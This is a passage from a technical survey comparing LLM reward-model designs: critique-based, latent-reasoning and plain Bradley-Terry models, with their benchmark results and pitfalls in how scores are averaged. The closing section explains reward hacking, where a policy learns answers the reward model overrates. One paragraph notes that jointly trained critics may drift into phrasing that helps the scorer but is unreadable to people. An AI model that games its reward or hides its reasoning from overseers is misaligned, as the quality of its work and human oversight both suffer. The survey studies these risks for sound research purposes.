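| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Critic-RM, best two critiques | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Critic-RM, best two, average of 32 scores | 91.0% | |

CLoud's lead over plain BT on RewardBench is 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in its own paper at the same model size. The smaller lead fits the earlier finding that critiques help weaker backbones most, since the original experiment started from a base model and this one from an instruction-tuned model. Critic-RM's lead of 4.1 points suggests that selecting the critiques matters more than having them. The paper reports results for only one backbone and compares its method with its own versions of the others.

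Like other label-based filters, this one can let through critiques with bad reasoning. The critiques also stay fixed once training starts, while the model that writes them keeps changing. The model learns to imitate the selected critiques whether or not they help the scalar head.

### LatentRM: rewarding critiques that help the head

Lee and colleagues' model, LatentRM, trains the critiques for that purpose. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the same language model. The generator, with weights θ, writes a critique z. The scorer, with weights φ, has a scalar head in place of the language head. LatentRM is listwise, so it evaluates all k answers to a prompt together. The generator writes a rubric, then an assessment of each answer, and finally a grade from 0 to 10 for each.

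The scorer reads the prompt, the answers and the whole critique. For answer i, the scalar head takes the scorer's internal vector h_i at the last token before the printed grade and computes the score s_i = wᵀh_i. At that position, the network has processed every assessment but not the grade for answer i. The reward is therefore s_i rather than the printed grade, which only marks where the head takes h_i.

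The training label y is a ranking, so the team uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. If y₁ is the best answer, y₂ the second best and so on, the probability of the ranking is

$$p_\phi(y\mid x,z)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

The first factor is the chance that the best answer comes first among all k. The second is the chance that the next best comes first among those left, and so on down the list. With two answers, the product is the Bradley-Terry formula.

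Nobody has labelled the right critique, so LatentRM treats it as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the input and the ranking. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the true ranking averaged over every critique the generator might write. Samples don't give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that average's logarithm, so LatentRM maximises a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[p_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

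The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The two sides are equal when every critique leads to the same probability.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) earlier derived the same bound to train models on mathematical proofs, where a reference proof exists but no program can check a new one. Lee and colleagues describe LatentRM as the first model to treat reasoning as a latent variable in this two-part design. The Critic-RM paper had already described critiques as latent variables and used Jensen's inequality to derive its losses, but it trained the model to imitate a fixed, filtered set of critiques.

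A more standard method would train another language model to write critiques after seeing the true ranking. This can tighten the bound, but it adds a large model to the training run. Lee and colleagues also object that such a model might invent a justification for whatever label it receives. RM-R1's corrected traces carry the same risk, but LatentRM's generator never sees the label.

### The two updates

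The scorer's update is ordinary supervised learning. For each sampled critique, it moves the scores so that the true ranking becomes more probable:

$$\nabla_\phi = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The generator's update follows from where θ appears in the objective. The objective is a weighted average. Each critique contributes the log-likelihood that the scorer assigns to the true ranking after reading it, and the weight is the probability that the generator writes that critique. Changing θ has no effect on the log-likelihoods, because they depend only on the scorer. It changes only the weights. The generator can therefore raise the average only by writing critiques with high log-likelihoods more often and those with low ones less often. This is reinforcement learning with the log-likelihood as the reward:

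$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\phi(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

The reward follows from the objective, so the developer doesn't have to design one. The generator writes eight critiques per prompt, and each critique's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. A critique in the wrong format gets an advantage one point below that of the worst valid critique.

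In the Schrödinger's cat question, answer A correctly names superposition and answer B incorrectly names entanglement. Suppose the generator writes two critiques. In the first, it writes that entanglement is the wrong concept, and the scorer then gives A 2.0 and B 0.5. In the second, it writes that both answers are accurate and B is slightly clearer, and the scorer gives A 0.4 and B 0.9.

| | First critique | Second critique |
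|---|---|---|
| Score gap, A minus B | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability of the true ranking | 0.818 | 0.378 |
| Reward (log-likelihood) | −0.201 | −0.974 |
| Advantage (reward minus average of −0.588) | +0.386 | −0.386 |
| Scorer's pull towards a wider gap | 0.182 | 0.622 |

The generator becomes more likely to write the first critique and less likely to write the second. The scorer learns mainly from the second, where it was wrong. It has to learn to prefer A even after reading a poor critique, which may mean giving more weight to the answers themselves.

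A right-or-wrong reward would also have favoured the first critique, but the two rewards differ when both critiques lead to the right ranking. If the second critique had produced a gap of +0.1 instead, a right-or-wrong reward would treat the critiques as equal and the generator would learn nothing. The log-likelihood rewards would be −0.201 and −0.644, so the generator would still learn to prefer the critique that made the scorer more confident.

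In the example, the average probability is 0.598, whose logarithm is −0.515, so the bound of −0.588 is too low by 0.073. Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. They also subtract a baseline computed from the other samples. With the two critiques above, the advantages would become +0.459 and −0.314, so training would penalize the weaker critique less than it rewards the stronger one. This version generally worked better in their experiments, although its gradients are noisier. LatentRM uses the simpler bound.

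Neither version requires the critique to be true or readable. Training rewards the generator for text that helps the scorer, and the two networks train together, so they could in principle develop phrasing that helps the scorer but makes little sense to a person. A developer who plans to read the critiques should check them separately.

### The four-way experiment

Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three alternatives, all built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained for one pass on the same data. The scalar model scores each answer separately, without a critique. The generative judge writes a critique and grades all the answers together, and is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for grades that rank the answers correctly. The multitask model has the same two networks as LatentRM, but its generator is trained with the same reward as the generative judge, so the scorer has no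 influence on the critiques.

The data came from five collections covering general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to expose judges' biases. From a pool of 80,000 prompts, the team removed the 40% whose rankings were easiest to predict from simple features of the text. A small network can predict such rankings from those features alone, so they are the most likely to teach a shortcut. That left 43,201 prompts for training and 4,799 for testing.

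The table gives in-distribution results as Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.712 means about 86% of pairs are in the right order. The other columns show out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Model | In-distribution τ | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
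| Generative judge, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8% | 86.9% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Scalar model | 0.673 | 75.7% | 86.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Generative judge, after RL | 0.588 | 81.3% | 86.2% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| Multitask model | 0.706 | 81.7% | 82.0% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 83.5% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

The scalar model fitted the training sources much better than the generative judge did, but it did worse on RM-Bench. Its accuracy dropped by 25.1 points from easy pairs to hard ones, even though the team had removed the most predictable examples. LatentRM's accuracy dropped by only 2.2 points, so its preference for elaborate answers had almost disappeared.

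Most of that improvement doesn't depend on LatentRM's objective. On RM-Bench, the multitask model beat the scalar model by 6.0 points, and LatentRM added another 1.1. On PPE Correctness, the figures were 6.1 and 0.2. The 0.2-point gain is too small to mean anything, and the 1.1-point gain could also be chance because each model was trained only once. Giving the scalar head a critique clearly helped in this experiment, but the evidence that the critique should be trained for the head is weak.

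The comparison with the scalar model isn't perfectly matched either. The two-network models have twice as many parameters in total and receive all the answers together, while the scalar model receives them one at a time. No baseline is a scalar model that receives all the answers together without a critique, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the critique from the benefit of comparing answers.

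### Overfitting in the generative judge

Reinforcement learning made the generative judge better on new prompts from its training sources and on RM-Bench, but lowered its PPE Correctness score from 67.2% to 64.0%, below the scalar model's 65.8%. Accuracy fell on all five parts of that benchmark, with the largest drop on code, from 56.9% to 50.0%, the level of guessing. Writing out its reasoning therefore did not prevent the judge from overfitting.

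The multitask model's generator trains with the same reward as the generative judge, so its critiques should be similar, yet its scorer reached 71.9%. The judge's reasoning had therefore probably kept most of its value, and much of what went wrong may have been in how the judge turned that reasoning into grades. However, the scorer also reads the answers, so it could have made up for poorer critiques.

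Lee and colleagues examined cases in which the generator's printed grades put the wrong answer first. LatentRM's scorer often still ranked the answers correctly, and did so more often than the multitask model's scorer. LatentRM's scorer evidently does more than copy the grades, so the printed grade can contradict the reward that the policy receives.

Critiques didn't help on safety or instruction following. On new safety prompts from the training sources, the scalar model had a τ of 0.929 and LatentRM 0.850. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, the scalar model scored 64.1%, LatentRM 55.4%, and the other critique-writing models between 52% and 57%. Instructions such as word limits can be hard to check by writing a critique. The authors suspect that the safety result is due to the training data, 70% of which was chat and mathematics.

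### Policy training and cost

The team then used each reward model to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen3.7-plus compared the resulting policies on 200 test prompts from each of the five sources, with a correction for length.

| Opponent | Win rate of the policy trained with LatentRM |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the generative judge | 51.5% |
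| Policy trained with the multitask model | 52.0% |

With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. LatentRM's policy was therefore better than the scalar model's, but not measurably better than the other two. It also wrote the shortest answers of the four trained policies, averaging 1,289 tokens. LatentRM's policy won slightly more often against the scalar model's policy than against the untrained one, so Lee and colleagues conclude that training with the scalar model made the policy worse. The difference is only 1.6 points, so it is safer to conclude that this training brought no visible improvement.

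The policy trained with the generative judge did about as well as the one trained with the multitask model, although the two reward models scored 7.9 points apart on PPE Correctness. The policies were tested on prompts from the same sources as the reward models' training data, so a weakness on unfamiliar prompts would be less likely to show.

All these results come from one model size and one random seed, so nobody knows how much they would vary between training runs. LatentRM also saves no computation compared with a generative judge, because the generator can write up to 8,192 tokens for each prompt and a second network of the same size then has to read everything. Training requires about 346,000 critiques, eight for each of 43,201 prompts.

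Listwise scoring offsets part of the extra computation, because one critique covers all the answers to a prompt, but an answer's score can then depend on which other answers are in the list and on their order. If writing critiques during policy training takes too much compute, a developer could instead use LatentRM as a teacher, averaging its scores over several critiques and training a single-pass student on the averages. Lee and colleagues did not try this, but *Z-Reward* did something similar for images.

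## Comparing the models with plain Bradley-Terry on held-out benchmarks

LatentRM's four-way experiment used the same training set and base model for every design. Most published comparisons between reasoning models and plain BT models are less controlled, so a lead of several points can come from a better base model, more data or a different way of calculating the score.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

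A comparison isolates the effect of reasoning only if both models start from the same backbone and train on the same preference pairs. It should also state how much inference compute each model uses, because a judge that votes over 32 long assessments may beat a scalar model while using thousands of times as much. The test data should be out-of-distribution, since a plain Bradley-Terry model can look competitive until it is tested on data from a different source than its training data.

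The generative and BT models cannot always share a backbone. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes BT models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team could not successfully train a generative model from that backbone, so it switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, which had already been trained to reason. Any lead the generative model has therefore includes the benefit of that earlier training.

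Leaderboard tables mix models that differ widely in size and training data. For example, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters side by side, trained on anything from a few thousand pairs to many millions.

Reports may also average scores on the same benchmark differently. RM-Bench has 129 chat prompts, 529 on mathematics, 228 on code and 441 on safety, and its intended score is the mean of the four subject scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, concluded that the developers of the judge RewardAnything-8B-v1 had averaged over prompts to get their published score of 86.4%. The mean over subjects is 83.1%. Averaging over prompts favours reasoning models because mathematics, where reasoning helps most, makes up 40% of the prompts.

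Wu and colleagues' own model, F/S-RM, has the same problem. Their table lists it at 87.9% on RM-Bench and a rival judge, BR-RM-Qwen-8B, at 85.0%. But the mean of F/S-RM's subject scores is 85.5%, only half a point above the rival. Averaging both models' scores over prompts instead puts the rival ahead, 89.0% to 87.9%.

JudgeBench scores also depend on the rule for answer order. RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, an average of 71.1%, but it scored 62.6% under the benchmark's stricter rule, which considers both orders together. Wu and colleagues' JudgeBench counts add up to 700 judgements, two for each of the 350 pairs, so F/S-RM apparently gets credit for each order separately. That is reasonable when comparing it with scalar models, but it favours F/S-RM in comparisons with judges scored by the stricter rule.

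### Judges trained on their own reasoning

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain Bradley-Terry model with a pairwise scalar model, a judge that outputs only a verdict token, and several judges that reason before giving a verdict. The study built every model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same preference pairs for each. The best reasoning judge was trained on its own reasoning traces with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made traces with correct verdicts more likely relative to traces with incorrect ones.

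One set of models trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 pairs about general instructions. On new UltraFeedback pairs, the BT model, the pairwise scalar model, the one-token judge and the best reasoning judge all scored about 73% to 74%. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the one-token judge scored 78.9%, and the BT model scored lower than both.

The other set of models was trained on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The BT model scored higher than the reasoning judge in-distribution, at about 94% against 90.2%. But it did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning group, which tests similar skills with data from other sources. The one-token judge scored 70.8% there, the untrained judge 76.6% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. A developer who had tested only on new UltraInteract pairs would have picked the BT model and missed this failure.

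All the reasoning scores are majority votes over 32 traces, and this inference budget weakens part of the result. The table shows how judges trained on UltraFeedback for three rounds score with and without voting.

| Traces used for training | New UltraFeedback pairs, one trace | 32 votes | RewardBench, one trace | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, right ones favoured over wrong ones | 72.1% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
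| Its own, right ones only | 66.1% | 67.4% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Justifications of a known answer | 71.2% | 73.2% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

With a single trace, the best reasoning judge scores 79.2% on RewardBench, about the same as the one-token judge's 78.9%. So for general instructions, most of the reasoning judge's advantage over a judge that doesn't reason came from voting.

The last row is relevant to RM-R1's corrected traces, which a model wrote after seeing the right answer. A judge trained entirely on such justifications did well in-distribution but scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench, and it got worse with every round. When trained on UltraInteract, this kind of judge scored 90.8% on new pairs and 58.2% on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications differed too much from the model's own writing. However, they also used a learning rate 20 times higher for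 this judge, which could have caused some of the decline.

Imitating a stronger teacher's traces did not help either. A judge trained to imitate only GPT-4's traces scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, lower on both than the judge trained to imitate its own correct traces.

### Short and long reasoning from the same labels

Mahan and colleagues' judges wrote fairly short assessments. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning works better, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the backbone. They started with about 10,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote ten traces for each pair, and the team dropped any pair where no trace reached the human verdict. They used the remaining 6,000 pairs for every model.

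The Think-RM team kept the longest correct trace for each pair, trained the judge to imitate it, and then applied GRPO. Two comparison judges learned to imitate short reasons written by either the human annotators or QwQ-32B. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the training source, on the harder HelpSteer3 dataset, and on two out-of-distribution benchmarks. The token counts are for RM-Bench.

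| Model | Tokens per pair | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 344 | 67.5% | 65.3% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| Plain BT | none | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Short human reasons | 102 | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Short QwQ-32B reasons | 401 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Short QwQ-32B reasons, 16 votes | 6,341 | 77.6% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
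| Long QwQ-32B traces | 3,229 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Long traces, then RL (Think-RM) | 1,799 | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

On RM-Bench, judging with short reasons did no better than plain BT, even with 16 votes, while judging with long traces did about seven points better. These figures are averages over prompts. Averaged over subjects, which is the usual measure, Think-RM scores 71.2% and plain BT 65.7%, a lead of 5.5 points.

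The judge that only imitated long traces did slightly worse than plain Bradley-Terry in-distribution and much better out of distribution. RL then raised its HelpSteer2 score by almost seven points and shortened its reasoning, but barely changed its accuracy on the two out-of-distribution benchmarks. In this experiment, imitation did not cause the overfitting that developers often worry about.

The models trained on the same 6,000 pairs, but the BT model learned only from the preference labels, while Think-RM also learned from millions of tokens of a stronger model's reasoning. The filter probably also favoured the reasoning judges, because it removed human preferences that QwQ-32B could not reach by reasoning. A developer with access to QwQ-32B could have used it to label many more pairs for the BT model, and the experiment doesn't show how a BT model trained on them would have performed.

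### Training on principles instead of preferences

*RLBFF* changes the labels to record whether an answer meets a named principle. Wang and colleagues began with written feedback on about 40,000 pairs of answers in HelpSteer3, and DeepSeek-V3 turned each comment into yes-or-no labels such as "accuracy of information: yes". The team kept a principle only if every annotator of that answer had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million labels to about 33,000 distinct ones.

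A scalar model built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reads a prompt, an answer and a principle. Its reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", so it needs only one token. A reasoning judge built on Qwen3-32B is trained on the same labels with GRPO, but reasons before it answers. The plain Bradley-Terry baseline uses the same backbone as the scalar model and was trained on preferences over similar prompts and answers.

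PrincipleBench, a new test of 487 pairs, asks which answer better satisfies a principle such as clarity or avoiding repetition.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BT, 70B | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Principle-trained scalar model, 70B | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| The same, with one principle for every test question | 81.9% | 70.9% | |
| Principle-trained reasoning judge, 32B | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

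The scalar model's lead over plain BT looks large for a model that writes no reasoning, and some of it comes from the principles the model was given. The team chose one principle for each category of test question. On RM-Bench's safety prompts, the principle was "safety compliance" where the model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" where it should answer, which reveals the desired behaviour. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the principle was "ethical compliance", which is an odd choice unless the team picked principles by how well they scored.

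The scalar model's lead over plain Bradley-Terry shrinks from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench when "accuracy of information" is the principle throughout. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the lead is 1.1 points on each benchmark even with the chosen principles.

The reasoning judge did better than the scalar model on both correctness benchmarks, even though its backbone was less than half the size. However, that backbone, Qwen3-32B, had already learned to reason. The judge took 512 node-hours to train and more than 10 seconds per task, while the scalar model took 24 node-hours and less than 0.1 seconds per task.

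On PrincipleBench the ranking reversed, and all four scalar models beat all five reasoning judges. The worst scalar model scored 87.5%, and the best reasoning judge scored 83.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code focus too much on correctness when the question is about clarity or repetition. Answer order can't explain their own judge's score, because that judge grades each answer separately. But PrincipleBench comes from the same annotation project as the team's training data, so it is closer to an in-distribution test for their models than for most of the outside judges.

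### One model that reasons only when unsure

In *RLBFF*, the scalar model and the reasoning judge have different backbones, whereas F/S-RM uses the same network for a fast verdict and slow reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained versions of it from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs sampled from RM-R1's data, mostly chat with some code and mathematics.

In fast mode, the model reads the prompt and both answers and outputs A or B as its first token. If z* is the right letter and z̄ the wrong one, the loss is

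$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fast}} = -\log\sigma\big(P(z^*)-P(\bar z)\big) - \lambda\log\big(P(A)+P(B)\big)$$

The first term has the Bradley-Terry form, but it uses the difference between two probabilities instead of between two scores. That difference can't exceed 1, so this term can't fall below 0.31. The second term discourages the model from giving probability to any other token.

Fast mode is therefore a pairwise judge, not a pointwise scalar head, so it can't score a single answer.

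The system starts slow mode by adding the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model then reasons before giving its verdict. GRPO trains this mode with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for invalid formatting.

The hybrid system tries fast mode first and measures its confidence in two ways:

$$C_I = |P(A)-P(B)|, \qquad C_T = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top 20}}\log P(t)$$

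C_I is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts, A and B. C_T is low when the model gives noticeable probability to the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B. The model reasons only if both values fall below their averages for training pairs that fast mode got right. For the 8B model, the threshold for C_I is 0.642, or a split of about 82% to 18%.

| Mode of the 8B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
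|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Slow | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Hybrid | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 84.3% |
| Tokens saved by hybrid, compared with slow | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

Reasoning adds 6.6 points on average, with the backbone and training pairs held constant. Slow mode received an extra stage of RL, but that stage barely changed fast mode's accuracy. The hybrid matches slow mode with 22.5% fewer tokens. It saves few tokens on JudgeBench because its confidence is rarely high there.

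These savings don't make the hybrid cheap. A fast verdict took 0.12 seconds and a slow one about 27, while the hybrid averaged 19.

The thresholds seem too cautious. The hybrid accepted 38.9% of its fast verdicts without further reasoning. Only 3.8% of those were wrong, and slow mode would have corrected fewer than a third of the errors. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues used C_I alone. Averaged over the three benchmarks, this simpler rule saved 41% of the tokens, nearly twice as much as the original rule, and scored 84.1%, which was 0.2 points lower.

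A system that always chose the right mode would reach 90.3% on JudgeBench, because fast mode was right on 18.1% of judgements that slow mode got wrong. The same system would reach 75% by choosing between two judges that guessed independently, so the 90.3% is less impressive than it sounds.

The team also trained slow mode by RL alone, skipping the fast stage. The 4B judge then scored 55.1% on JudgeBench, down from 69.4% with the full recipe, often because it never reached a final verdict. It scored 89.8% on RewardBench and 85.0% on RM-Bench, both within a point of the full recipe. JudgeBench has the longest inputs of the three, which may have contributed to the larger drop there. The 8B judge lost 4.3 points on RewardBench, 4.8 on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench. Unlike a usual warm start, the fast stage contains no reasoning traces, but learning to give a verdict was apparently enough to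 stabilise the reasoning that followed.

### A plain BT model with much more data

The strongest evidence against the need for reasoning comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained pointwise scalar models on 26 million curated preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The Qwen3-8B version scored 93.7% on RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench, an average of 83.2%. With the same backbone, F/S-RM's fast mode averaged 77.6%, 6.6 points below its slow mode. Setting aside the difference in design, the larger dataset closed 5.6 points of that gap.

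The remaining gap may come from how the scores were averaged. F/S-RM's RewardBench score is also an average over prompts. With means over groups and subjects on both benchmarks, its overall average falls from 84.3% to 83.1%, slightly below the Skywork model's. But some of the Skywork figures may be averages over prompts as well. For example, Liu and colleagues list 72.2% on RM-Bench for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, while Wang and colleagues give 70.7%. Depending on how the Skywork figures were averaged, F/S-RM leads by about a point or not at all.

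Wu and colleagues' table leaves out the best Skywork model of this size, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 96.4%, 92.8% and 80.0% on the three benchmarks, an average of 89.7%. Surprisingly, it beat the Qwen3-8B model by 10 points on RM-Bench, although both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Those pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so a developer should check them for overlap with the benchmarks before relying on that margin.

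The training data for these models depended heavily on generative judges. In the first stage of curation, human annotators labelled some pairs with the help of search engines and other tools, and language models labelled others using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, looked for similar unlabelled pairs and repeated the process eight times, which produced about a million pairs. The second stage used the reward models and language models, without human annotators, to check existing labels and select which pairs to keep.

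Careful curation improved the models more than extra data or a judge's labels alone. In a test with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the first model. With about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8B model outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3.

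The annotators' tools also mattered. Labels that people made from only the conversation and two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while labels made with the help of guidelines, search engines and language models improved it by 3.2 points.

### Creative writing

Mathematics and code have right answers that reasoning can uncover. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) instead tested stories, using votes on a Reddit forum to label which of two stories written for the same prompt readers preferred. The preferred story was always posted later, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The team also balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had originally won 65% of the time.

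The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs. The best plain Bradley-Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with readers on 78% of test pairs. A judge that output only a verdict token also reached 78%. A judge that first wrote out reasoning distilled from GPT-4.1 reached 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, reached 73%.

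Reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by about six points. One likely reason is that the teacher, GPT-4.1, agreed with readers only 70% of the time when it judged the stories itself. The student had no RL stage to correct what it learned from GPT-4.1's explanations. Larger students did better, reaching 74%, so the result is better evidence about distilling weak explanations into a small model than about reasoning in general.

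The test is also in-distribution, because its stories come from the same forum as the training data. In a separate study, the BT model ranked stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Fein and colleagues showed people the highest- and lowest-ranked story for each of 40 prompts. People chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. That is a weak result given how far apart the model had ranked the two stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

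### Results by subject and difficulty

The value of reasoning depends on the subject, which averages don't show. The table gives the difference in RM-Bench accuracy, in points, between a model that writes reasoning and one that doesn't. Only the Think-RM column compares a reasoning judge directly with plain BT.

| Subject | Think-RM minus plain BT | F/S-RM 8B, slow minus fast | *RLBFF*, reasoning judge minus scalar model |
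|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +12.8 | +13.7 | +10.1 |
| Code | +0.8 | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| Chat | +5.3 | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Safety | +3.2 | +1.4 | −1.4 |

Mathematics is the only subject with a large gain in all three experiments. Code improved greatly in two, both with Qwen3 judges, which could reason before this training. Chat and safety don't reliably improve.

Reasoning also does little for questions that depend on knowing a fact, because a longer assessment can't supply a fact the model never learned. On JudgeBench, slow mode raised the 8B F/S-RM from 58.6% to 77.6% on reasoning questions and from 67.9% to 81.0% on coding. On knowledge questions, the 8B model fell from 62.6% to 61.9% and the 4B model from 63.6% to 58.0%. The Skywork model with the Llama backbone scored 76.6% on knowledge, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 67.5% at its highest effort. On reasoning questions,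 o3-mini led by 89.8% to 75.5%.

RM-Bench's three difficulty levels show how much each model relies on style. The papers calculate averages differently, so the drop in score from easy to hard within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Model | Writes reasoning | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BT, 70B (*RLBFF*) | no | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% | 25.0 |
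| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | no | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | no | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Principle-trained scalar model, 70B | no | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% | 5.0 |
| F/S-RM 8B, fast | no | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | −2.1 |
| Principle-trained reasoning judge, 32B | yes | 88.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 5.5 |
| F/S-RM 8B, slow | yes | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 2.1 |

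Plain Bradley-Terry models do better on easy pairs but usually worse on hard ones. With the Qwen3-8B backbone, F/S-RM beat the Skywork model on hard pairs by 17 points in slow mode and 11 in fast mode, despite training on a tiny fraction of the data.

A model evidently doesn't have to write out its reasoning to resist style. F/S-RM's fast mode and the principle-trained scalar model both read an instruction about what to judge and answer through a language model's ordinary output layer instead of a new scalar head. These features may keep them from relying on style, but they aren't the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained their scalar model on a single principle, helpfulness, accuracy still fell by 13 points from easy to hard pairs. Training on many principles reduced the fall to 5 points. A one-token judge with a clear instruction seems well worth testing against a plain BT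 model for developers who can't run reasoning at scale.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

RewardBench has become nearly useless for choosing between good models. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 table, 19 of the 25 models score between 90.2% and 95.1%. Two of them, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and the judge EvalPlanner-Llama-3.1-70B, both score 93.9%, but they score 65.8% and 50.9% on JudgeBench. The rule about answer order may partly explain that gap. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open models and found that an increase from about 80% to more than 90% on RewardBench did not reliably come with higher scores on other tests. Formatting can also reveal which RewardBench answer is correct. In the mathematics prompts, the correct answer often puts its result in a box, while the wrong one puts it after "# Answer".

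RM-Bench as a whole is also approaching its ceiling. An experimental Skywork model, which was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averaged 96.0%. Scores on the hard pairs still vary widely, from 42.1% to 93.5% in Liu and colleagues' table. Small reward models remain well below the maximum score on JudgeBench, but it has only 350 pairs, so a score near 73% has a margin of error of almost five points either way. That is too wide to distinguish F/S-RM's slow mode, its hybrid and the Skywork model with the same backbone.

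*RewardBench 2* is harder, but scalar models were already scoring well on it by mid-2025. The Skywork model with the Llama backbone scored 84.1%, while LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge that follows written criteria, scored 82.1%. Prompted chatbots scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%, but much stronger judges have appeared since, so those scores are a poor guide to the best available in late 2026.

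Parts of this benchmark are also close to saturated. The same Skywork model scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 66.2% on following precise instructions, where most of the models listed scored below 50%. The most informative public tests are now the precise-instruction questions, RM-Bench's hard pairs and PPE Correctness, on which the larger Skywork models scored between 72% and 87%.

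## Testing the reward model by training a policy against it

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers chosen in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the answers, and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely, even when the scores are too high. The policy therefore drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. For example, a reward model might rank 95% of test pairs correctly but give top scores to a rare kind of bad answer, which may not appear in the test set at all. After enough updates, the policy may produce mostly answers of that kind. This is called reward hacking, where the reward model's scores rise while the answers get worse by the intended standard.

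During policy training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the reward model's accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers can therefore be misleading.

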